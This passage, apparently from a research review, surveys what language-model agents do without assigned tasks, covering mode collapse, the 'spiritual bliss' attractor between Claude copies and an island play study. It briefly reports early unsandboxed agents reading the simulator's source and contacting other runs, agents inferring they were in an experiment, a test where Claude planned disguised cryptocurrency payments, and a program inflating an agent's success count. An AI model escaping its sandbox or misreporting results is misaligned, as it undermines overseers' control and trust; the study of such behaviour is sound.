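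Lidayan and colleagues checked which intrinsic rewards were higher for people who explored well. They visited a wider variety of states and had more empowerment, but they didn't gain more information. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so variety may be a better guide early on and empowerment a better one later. The result for information gain depends on a rough measure that increases whenever a player tries an action they have rarely tried in that situation, so a player could score well by pressing buttons that do nothing.

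In a preliminary finding, the children who explored best also tended to state more goals aloud, such as "I need meat!" This didn't hold for adults. The finding is only a correlation, so stating goals may help children explore, or children who explore well may have more goals to state.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Some researchers already use language models to choose goals for other learners, so it matters how closely the models resemble people. A learner rewarded only for learning progress could spend forever on trivial variations of a task, so OMNI, a 2024 system, asks a language model which tasks are interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, does the same for environments written in code. As Molinaro and colleagues explain, this approach assumes that models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Automated research systems, which choose scientific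 questions as well as answering them, depend on a similar assumption.

They point out that earlier work got impressive results without checking the assumption against people's choices. Their own results count against it to some extent, because people in the potion game kept moving to new goals after finding an easy success, while three of the five models almost never did. An earlier study with the same game, by Molinaro, Colas, Oudeyer and Collins, linked people's choices to a form of learning progress, which a judge of interesting tasks should ideally be able to recognise.

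But the models in the potion game didn't have to judge anything. A model that keeps making one potion might still rank six potions sensibly if asked which would teach a beginner most. The designer of such a system can also show the judge a list of tasks the learner has already mastered and ask for something different, which would rule out the repetition seen in the game. A judge also doesn't have to match people to be useful. Molinaro and colleagues accept that human choices aren't always the right target. In the fishing game, for example, people persist for too long.

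A judge that gives nearly the same answer every time is a more practical worry. If many learners consult copies of one model, they may all pursue the same few goals.

### Why copies of one model choose alike

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are when there is no right answer. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. To compare the answers, the researchers used another program to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

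Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers that fell into two visible groups. Answers in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

Randomly paired answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Two descriptions of the same phone case will resemble each other whoever writes them, so a fairer comparison would be 50 people answering the same request. The researchers leave open why different models agree, but suggest shared training data or training on one another's output as possible causes. Agreement in writing also doesn't always extend to choices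 of goal. In the potion game, copies of the same model chose alike, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion and Qwen3 32B the later ones.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model's answers are so similar to each other. They argue that human raters prefer familiar text, and that training on their ratings concentrates the model's answers on whatever was already most typical, a narrowing known as mode collapse.

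The argument starts with the usual way of training on human preferences. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to a response y, and r(y) the reward, an estimate of how much raters would like it. Training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The mathematical solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the response's real quality, u(y), and a bonus for being typical, α ln π₀(y). The bonus is larger for text that the original model finds more probable. Because exp((α/β) ln π₀(y)) equals π₀(y) to the power α/β, substituting the two parts gives

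π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several responses are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the original distribution raised to the power γ, and γ is above 1 whenever raters have any preference for typical responses.

Suppose the original model gives three equally good options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so each probability is squared, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The last column of the table shows how often two copies of the model would pick the same option, which is the sum of the squares of that row's probabilities.

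| Power γ | First option | Second option | Third option | Two copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% |

A modest preference in the original model can therefore become a near certainty, even though the raters don't consider the first option any better. For a single choice like this one, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ.

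To check that raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of responses that had received the same rating for correctness. The response that was more probable under a base model (one that has had only pretraining) tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

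Their remedy is to ask the model for several responses, each with a probability, instead of just one. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Much of the original variety therefore survives training, and a different request can bring it out.

### Objections to the typicality account

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that raters' preferences only partly explain the loss of diversity. They measured the diversity of poems at each stage of training for Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, cut this to 20.8%, and preference training then cut it to 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved diversity, but the typicality argument applies only to preference training.

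Training a model to imitate examples doesn't always reduce its diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too diverse to begin with, and that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity towards the target, depending on the model and the data. The paper does agree that preference training reduces diversity, partly because raters prefer typical text.

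The chat format may also be a cause. Developers wrap each conversation in a fixed template that marks where the user's message and the model's reply begin. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make a model's responses considerably less varied, even at high temperatures. Training on correct answers may also contribute, since Gu and colleagues found a strong bias towards one digit in a reasoning model.

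It is also unclear how much the probabilities contribute to the remedy. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the possible answers worked about as well as asking for answers with probabilities. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 93% of the valid answers and the request with probabilities covered 87%, although the request with probabilities did slightly better when the instruction was in the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4. Single requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01, so for jokes at least, most of the gain came from asking for a list. These results weaken the case for verbalised probabilities but not the claim that raters prefer typical text.

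The evidence for this account comes from poems, jokes and ratings of chatbot answers, so applying it to goals is an extrapolation. If six potions are equally good choices, the account predicts that copies of a model will mostly choose whichever one the original model slightly preferred, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first on the list. Repetition within a run may have a different cause, such as the earlier choices in the context. A model can also vary its goals within a run while its copies behave alike. Each of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs covered many potions, yet nearly all 50 runs ended with almost the same test score.

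## What do language models do when told they have no task?

In the potion game, players chose from six goals. Szeider instead told six leading models of 2025 that they had no task, and ran each one three times for ten cycles per run.

### Ten cycles with a notebook

In each cycle of Szeider's scaffold, the agent reasons, uses its tools and writes a final response. The scaffold passes that response to the next cycle as a private note from the agent to itself. The agent can write, read, list, search and delete notes that persist between cycles. It can also message a human operator, who gives short answers but doesn't start conversations. It has no other tools, so it can't run code.

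The system prompt isn't neutral. It mentions continuous exploration, states that all activity must originate from the agent, and ends with "Enjoy!" This wording may explain why no agent spent its ten cycles doing nothing, but it can't explain the differences between the six models, since they all received the same prompt.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents carried out projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophised about their own nature.

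| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **All runs** | **7** | **4** | **7** |

One o3 agent decided to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a chemical called a pheromone, and some search programs imitate this to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote an algorithm, analysed a simple case with two routes, and wrote a Python script to test the idea on a grid. It couldn't run the script, so in the last cycle it worked through the code in text and found four bugs. It predicted that its algorithm would fail less often than the ordinary one, but couldn't check.

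A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself. The agent called this an "exciting discovery" and made a new prediction that was much harder to get wrong, that it would begin the following cycle with some kind of internal reflection rather than a message.

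An Opus agent wrote in its first cycle that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. It started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and compared its own identity to a jazz improvisation. It then moved on to Gödel's theorems, a theory of consciousness, and chaos theory. Near the end, the operator said their exchange wasn't an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent concluded that scarcity gives things meaning.

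That ending depended on something the operator said. Earlier in the same run, the agent had also switched to scientific theories because the operator questioned its use of Gödel. The models that never built projects also wrote to the operator most. Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 messages per run, Opus 4.1 averaged 7.7 and Gemini 5.3, while the other three models averaged between 0.7 and 2.3. Philosophical agents may simply be more likely to start conversations, but the operator's replies could also have kept them on philosophy.

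Three runs per model is a small sample, and Szeider set the temperature at 0.2 or below, which removes much of the random variation between runs. Even so, Grok 4 followed all three patterns at a temperature of 0. The categories also overlap. Grok's one project was a system for simulating emotions, which Szeider counts as engineering "with philosophical undertones".

No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is some evidence against the idea that agents seek power whatever their goal, but they had little opportunity to gain power in ten cycles with a notebook.

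### Stock exercises

Nachkov and colleagues put their agent in a more practical setting. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could run code and read, write and list files. At the start of each run, the scaffold prompted it to propose a task, taking its long-term notes into account. The agent then carried out the task and saved a summary. Afterward, the scaffold cleared everything except the files.

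Left to itself, the agent wrote small programs. Besides the calculator and the number checkers described earlier, it made a temperature converter and a palindrome detector. It solved its own tasks very well but was much worse at choosing them, partly because poor notes led it to repeat itself. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task accordingly, but it failed to save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

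These observations, such as the agent's habit of rereading the same files, come from one small model, and Nachkov and colleagues don't count how often each problem occurred.

More capable models can also fall back on familiar exercises. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes leaving coding agents on an empty computer for 42 rounds and telling them to decide for themselves what to do. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the experiment several times on a fresh machine, and each agent always returned to its own theme, even when Claude changed programming language. By the end, both had produced code that was hard to maintain, and Claude had put tens of thousands of lines in a single file.

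In one version, Ou added a guideline to the prompt telling Claude to spend about 80% of its effort on consolidating existing work and 20% on exploring. Claude then moved on to more advanced relatives of the Game of Life, whereas without the guideline it kept adding shallow features. Ou's account is an informal blog essay that doesn't give the number of restarts, so it's weaker evidence than a controlled study.

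Claude mostly wrote about itself in Szeider's study but built software in Ou's. The prompts and probably the model versions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Claude philosophised partly because it had nothing else to work on. That can't be the only reason, because o3 had the same limited tools and still wrote a program.

### Two copies in conversation

Another way to remove the task is to let two copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on its checks of the model, describes such a test. The prompts were as open as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or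 blank messages standing for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The drift toward spiritual language can also happen when the model has a task. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave the model a task or role. In one of these tests, Claude began by planning a hidden network with ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments and ended with Buddhist phrases.

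When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The fixed length of the other conversations may therefore have caused much of what came after the thanks, because the models had to keep replying when they would otherwise have stopped.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compared several generations of Claude, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance, while Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience.

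The way conversations ended also changed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss in 32% of its conversations, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Opus 4.6 instead ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop talking. In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but they drifted away from it within a few turns. Anthropic describes "a lack of directedness" across all the models.

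This repetition doesn't fit the prediction that agents repeat themselves once easy novelty runs out. A conversation on any subject has almost unlimited room for novelty, yet the copies were repeating themselves within 30 turns.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) has no section on conversations between copies. The most recent comparison, from outside Anthropic, is *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), which ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, assigned stretches of each conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5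 mostly didn't.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the state had disappeared by the 4.5 generation. However, the two groups used different prompts and probably measured different things. Anthropic looked for long runs of celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capitals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted meditative language and "symbolic compression", a phase in which messages shrink to symbols. An exchange of single emoji might count as bliss in their study but as a different ending in Anthropic's.

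After these conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, and most of the models with room to improve responded safely clearly more often. The gains were larger after conversations that reached bliss, but those conversations came mainly from different models than the rest. Harmful requests to DeepSeek also succeeded less often after a conversation about arithmetic, so the spiritual content may not matter much.

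Spiritual bliss may be one example of a broader tendency for each model to settle into its own style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They compared the responses' meanings numerically, as Jiang and colleagues did, after subtracting the average for each topic. By this measure, responses from different models started close together and then separated, and repeated debates by the same model ended with similar responses. The pattern also appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of arguing for and against.

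One of Ko and Geiping's measures divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of the first model's responses around their own centre. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the ratio is always above 1 if both groups vary. This is because the average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each group. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four were below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence that the endings are specific to each model.

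### Where the drift comes from

Szeider thinks training text best explains the behaviour of his agents. Human writing contains much philosophy and fiction about thinking machines, and a model told that it is free may produce more of the same. The stock exercises of Nachkov and colleagues also fit this explanation. It is less able to explain why GPT-5 always built something and Opus 4.1 never did, since leading models probably learn from much of the same public text.

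Differences in character could explain that. Post-training teaches a model to play an assistant with a certain manner, and developers choose different manners. Ko and Geiping discuss an argument that this character is only thinly defined, so patterns from the training data fill in whatever the developers left out. With no user and no task, there is more to fill in. The changes between Claude generations fit this explanation, but the training text presumably changed too, and Anthropic says that spiritual bliss emerged without any intentional training for it. Bliss also appears in Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, so it doesn't depend on a character unique to Claude.

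Neither account explains why the conversations escalate. Ko and Geiping describe another explanation, in which each copy returns its partner's warmth in a slightly stronger form. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the warmth would roughly double after seven replies (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.9) and reach about 17 times its original level after 30. Real conversations needn't grow warmer at a steady rate, but this compounding would explain why copies that stopped after seven turns were grateful without becoming mystical.

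Lopez-Sola and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind because different models reach the bliss state from different starting points. However, three of their seven models mostly did not reach it under the same conditions, so feedback seems to amplify a tendency that the model already has. Feedback also can't explain how the runs begin. Copies of Claude Opus 4 brought up the subject of consciousness almost immediately, and Szeider's Opus agent was writing about its own nature in its first cycle, before there was much to amplify.

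The same model can behave differently with a different partner. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview responds to a user who repeatedly sends only the word "hi". It often wrote long serial stories instead of going in circles about how to end the conversation. In one story, 11 animals confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The user's messages offered almost no warmth or politeness for the model to reflect. The set-up differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the partner's replies contribute to the drift.

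*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single models, with no second copy to talk to, also produce first-person reports of experience when a prompt makes them keep attending to their own processing. It compares these reports with the conversations between copies of Claude. Anthropic's copies chose to discuss consciousness themselves, whereas these prompts lead models to the subject, so the results show how easily models take it up but not why they choose it.

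Text already in the context strongly affects what some models say about themselves. At the end of his runs, Szeider asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). He then swapped in a different model, kept the agent's history, and asked again. Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet 4's. GPT-5's ratings varied less, with averages between 1.0 and 3.7.

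In a further test reported in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026), four models worked on an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. A tool that did nothing except announce a "reset" lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on average, while a neutral status message had little effect. Szeider leaves open whether the reset message changed some internal state or only which words seemed to fit. Either way, an agent's remarks about its own nature are poor evidence of why it took up the subject.

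Researchers could separate the effects of training text from those of trained character by running the same conversations with versions of one model saved at successive stages of training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 70B in this way, using a questionnaire about the world. The pretrained version described the world as about as good and safe as people do, while the post-trained version described it as less good and safe. The study didn't include free conversations between models, which would show whether the drift to spiritual themes is already there after pretraining.

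## What do agents do with a body and a world but no objective?

Szeider's agents could do little except write, and many of them wrote about themselves. Cloos and colleagues gave their agents a body and things to pick up. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7, to a character on a simulated island. Thirteen copies spent thirty hours alone, each on its own island.

### A world with no score

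The island has eleven flat-topped hills. The tallest, the Spire, is too high to reach by jumping from the platform below it. An agent has six commands, which make its body walk to a position, jump, stop, or pick up, place or throw an object. It observes the world only as text that lists every object's name, position, size and colour. The agent also has a command line, so it can write programs that issue the commands, and some agents did this to lay out patterns or bowling pins. The objects obey simulated physics, with an added rule that the agents had to discover, which is that throwing the rock hard enough produces up to eight new cubes.

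Every hour, a reset cleared the agent's context and returned the objects to their starting places. Two memory files survived. One was a log of events that the agent could add to but not rewrite, and the other held knowledge and techniques. At the start of each session, the scaffold put the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of every logged event into the system prompt, so the agent could see what it had already done.

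In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the island's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them. Some also worked out from the folder structure that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what the researchers might be testing. In the main runs, agents could access only the island and their own files.

Cloos told Wright (2026, *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*) that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, but the standing instructions were still fairly long. They described the agent as "a being living in your world" named Eko, and included requests to keep its workspace tidy, revise its notes and avoid wasting time in a loop with the automatic reply. According to the persona file, Eko hates acting blindly, has strong opinions and may swear.

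### Thirty hours

Agent 9 tried to climb the Spire in its first hour but did not reach the top. In the second, it found that, contrary to its notes, it could put the rock down as a step. It carried the rock up a neighbouring hill, stacked cubes on it and jumped across to the top. After discovering that the rock makes cubes, it spelled "EKO" on the ground with 31 of them. In hour 5 it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial. It later laid the ring flat on a raised ridge as a basketball hoop and set up ten cubes for bowling. From hour 15 it laid out a different pattern on the ground every hour, including a sundial, several stars and the constellation Orion.

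The other runs went differently, even though the model, the prompt and the island were the same. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the sea, and Wright reports that it made a memorial from four cubes and walked to each compass point in turn. Some agents also spent time doing nothing, answering each automatic message with a single full stop, often after saying they were taking a rest.

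Agent 12 mostly drew. This was the agent that had recorded jumping as useless for climbing and warned itself not to waste time trying. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it laid out a figure on the ground with the same twelve cubes and the ring. It started a session by looking through the list of earlier figures and choosing something new, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor. For a Christmas tree, it wrote a program that planned a route around the cubes it had already placed.

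Agent 10 spent much of its 22nd hour juggling. It wrote a program that threw two cubes straight up, a tenth of a second apart, then caught and rethrew each in turn. The program reported that all ten cycles succeeded. The agent logged this as a breakthrough and built a "Juggler's Monument" out of the rock, the ring and five cubes.

Next the agent tried fifty cycles, and its program counted fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. A cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so fifty real cycles would have taken more than two minutes, and the agent noticed the contradiction immediately. After the first cycle, the program had been grabbing each cube again before it was out of reach. The agent concluded that its earlier record was probably mostly false too, and started again with a pause between cycles. The first pause was too short and the attempt failed, but with a longer pause the agent completed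 ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It then logged a correction and rewrote its juggling instructions.

This episode is relevant to the prediction that agents inflate whatever they can count. The agent invented the count, its program inflated it, and the agent discarded the inflated record. But it had already built a monument to ten recorded cycles, most of them probably false, and it caught the error only at fifty cycles, when the timing was absurd. Cloos and colleagues chose this episode for close analysis, so it doesn't show how often agents check their own records.

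How quickly an agent ran out of new things to do depends on what counts as new. The researchers counted the different activities each agent had tried, using a fixed list of 25 labels, five of them catch-alls such as "other sport". Because the list is fixed, the count has to level off however inventive the agent is. It also misses variety within a label, since a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat all count as drawings. By these labels, agent 9's activities narrowed sharply halfway through its run, when it turned to ground patterns. Other agents were still finding new things late in their runs. Six discovered that a throw goes higher if made in mid-jump, in hours 5, 5, 6, 13, 13 and 23.

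### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with accounts of play by the historian Johan Huizinga, the sociologist Roger Caillois, the philosopher Bernard Suits and the psychologist Gordon Burghardt, who studies play in animals. They draw four signatures of play from these accounts.

| Signature | An example from the island |
|---|---|
| Self-made rules and challenges | Agent 1 set out to circle a monument by jumping between eight cubes without touching the ground |
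| Repetition with variation | Agent 1 threw a cube up, walked away and came back to catch it, first over 11 metres and then over 23 |
| Make-believe | Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at 16:00, stood where the hour hand would point |
| Goals held lightly and pursued for their own sake | Agent 1 planned a tour of the island's four tips, fell into a gap between them, and decided to touch eight corners instead |

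To compare models, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read three runs at a time, one each by Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with the model names removed. Opus 5 picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on every signature, using examples of ordinary human play as a guide. For self-made rules, moving a ball towards a target scores 0, and requiring it to bounce exactly three times before each attempt scores 50. A complete game with a boundary, a marked line and a winning condition scores 100. Only actions on the island counted, so an agent couldn't raise its score by writing that it was playing.

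Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times as many points as Haiku 4.5 on each signature, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. These totals add up the scores of all episodes in a run, so they don't show whether the larger model's episodes were more playful or just more numerous.

In a separate exercise, a language model read one thirty-hour run at a time and listed every episode it found with at least one of the signatures, 682 in total.

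| Agent | Runs | Episodes | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code | 5 | 112 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | 75 | 15 |

The researchers told this judge that finding nothing was acceptable, but they also asked for an exhaustive report in the manner of "an attentive ethologist", a scientist who studies animal behaviour. The judge applied a generous standard, and one of its episodes describes what most programmers would call debugging. The episode begins when agent 1 notices that the simulation is running at about 62 steps a second, not the 600 in its notes, and the agent then rechecks its walking speed and jump height.

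### What thirty hours of notes were worth

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents four goals it hadn't practised for, with an hour per goal in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents, identical except for their empty memory files, attempted the same goals.

| Goal | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
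| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-cube towers, so building a third requires knowing that the rock makes more. One of the newcomers discovered this during the test. It built two towers and declared the goal met, since twelve cubes allowed no more. Having stopped working on the goal, it looked for something "fun" to do, fetched the rock and noticed an unfamiliar cube beside it. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and finished with at least five towers.

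The experienced agents had the same weights as the newcomers, so any advantage had to come from their files. To test this, the researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and compared the edited agent with the original over five runs of each goal.

Agent 2 built six towers on average with its notes intact and two without its notes about making cubes. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Agent 1 normally landed a cube on the Spire in 60 seconds by throwing it in mid-jump. Without its notes on that technique, it took 19 minutes. Agent 7, by contrast, was held back by a false note that placing cubes on top of one another was unreliable and that it should throw them into position. Erasing this belief made its tallest tower significantly taller. On the project's website, Cloos and colleagues describe a superstition about placing cubes that cut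 one agent's tower count to roughly a tenth.

Agent 1 also got more objects onto the Spire after losing the throwing technique, perhaps because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable. This result is less secure than the others because it was unexpected and is one of twelve comparisons (three edits tested on four goals). The main effects were large and appeared where the researchers expected them, although they come from three agents chosen for the purpose.

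These edits come close to the test for retained learning that Amayuelas and colleagues propose, in which an agent must lose an ability when it loses its notes. Their test measures success at tasks rather than the accuracy of predictions, but agent 1's notes also contained predictions. In its sixth hour, the agent threw a cube straight up during a jump. It expected the cube to peak at 26 metres, but the cube reached about 32. The agent guessed that the cube had picked up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while the agent was falling should peak lower than one thrown while it was standing, even if released from a greater height. The agent wrote this prediction down and tested it. The cube peaked at 16.3 metres, compared with 19.6 for a standing throw.

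The island's code confirms the guess. A thrown object leaves with velocity s·d + 6u + 0.35v, where s is the chosen speed (10 at most), d is the direction, u points straight up and v is the agent's velocity. An agent throwing the cube straight up at full speed launches it at 16 metres per second if standing, 19.5 if rising at 10 metres per second, and 12.5 if falling at 10. The researchers didn't know about the last term, which a coding model had added while writing the simulator.

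Some of the experiments were worse. One agent concluded that the ring flies farther than other objects because its shape is aerodynamic, but the island has no air, and the agent had compared throws that weren't alike.

The newcomers had no experience, so the comparison shows that thirty hours on the island help, but it doesn't show that play in particular helps. A group that spent thirty hours on assigned practice, or on a systematic survey of the island, might have done as well or better. Ye and colleagues also found that notes from exploration can improve later performance, and their agents had been told to gather useful information.

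### Without the persona, and with other models

The five agents without the persona file took up about the same range of activities as the original thirteen. They still built, climbed and drew without being told they were curious. Cloos and colleagues didn't include them in either of the play ratings, so the ratings don't show whether they also invented rules and pretended that cubes were other things, which is more relevant to play.

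The persona did affect how the agents wrote. The file gives "holy shit" as an example of acceptable swearing, and agent 10 wrote "HOLY SHIT" when it first succeeded at juggling.

Changing the model had a clearer effect on the agents' behaviour. The five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the full system prompt and persona. Yet only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported making a ground pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. The system prompt asks for a clean, well-organised workspace, so they may have been following a different part of the same instructions.

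Some of this difference could come from the coding assistants, which changed along with the models. The list of activities might also favour Claude. The researchers wrote it after watching recorded runs, and if those were mostly Claude's, other models' habits would have been more likely to be classed as "other". Neither problem affects the gap in play ratings between Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and that gap is further evidence that the model matters.

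### Play, or something that resembles it?

Cloos and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoy anything. Burghardt agrees that the agents meet some of his criteria, according to *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone* (2026), while other researchers want more evidence about cognition and motivation. Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) quotes one of them, the Berkeley cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu, as saying that the agents might be "just trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans".

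The prompt strongly encourages activity, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-5.5 agents had the same prompt and did much less. Role-playing a curious character and playing aren't clearly opposites either, since children who pretend to be pirates are doing both. The role-playing objection matters if the agents were carrying out an assignment to seem curious, because play is supposed to be voluntary. The best test would be to rate the existing transcripts of the runs without the persona for signs of play, which would require no new runs.

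Imitation is harder to rule out. Bowling, basketball, Christmas trees, constellations and memorials to something lost all come from human culture. The agents may also have taken hints from the names of objects, since they saw the world as text. The label "Ring" could suggest a hoop, for example, and "Spire" a climb. The researchers could rename everything with made-up words, as Molinaro and colleagues did in the potion game, and see whether basketball still appears.

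Cloos and colleagues answer that replaying memorised examples can't explain everything, because the island was new to the model and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This is true of the techniques, since agent 1 could not have learned from any training text how much of its own speed a cube would inherit. But it doesn't show that the agents' choice of activities was new. An agent can work out how to place twelve cubes accurately and still use them to draw familiar hearts and stars. Phillip Isola, a co-author of the study, accepts much of this. Slashdot quotes him describing the system as "an artifact that learned from our culture".

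An automatic message told agents to continue whenever they stopped. Many sessions would have been short without it, so the scaffold is part of the reason agents didn't simply wait. But the message can't explain what they did next. Copies of Claude that had to keep talking to each other ended up trading emoji or discussing why they couldn't stop. Agents on the island built towers and juggled, probably because they had objects to use. Some agents replied with just a full stop, which was enough to satisfy the message.

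The last of the four signatures is the weakest. A young animal at play uses energy that it could have used to find food, so it makes sense to say that it plays for play's sake. Nothing on the island was worth anything, so an agent gained nothing from whatever it did there. Agent 10's refusal to count false catches is better evidence, since it gave up a record it had already celebrated. The template for its knowledge file did tell it to correct disproven beliefs immediately, but nobody had told it to go back and juggle properly. A more demanding experiment would give agents a useful task alongside the toys and test whether they still spend time on the toys.

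### Would a curiosity reward produce the same behaviour?

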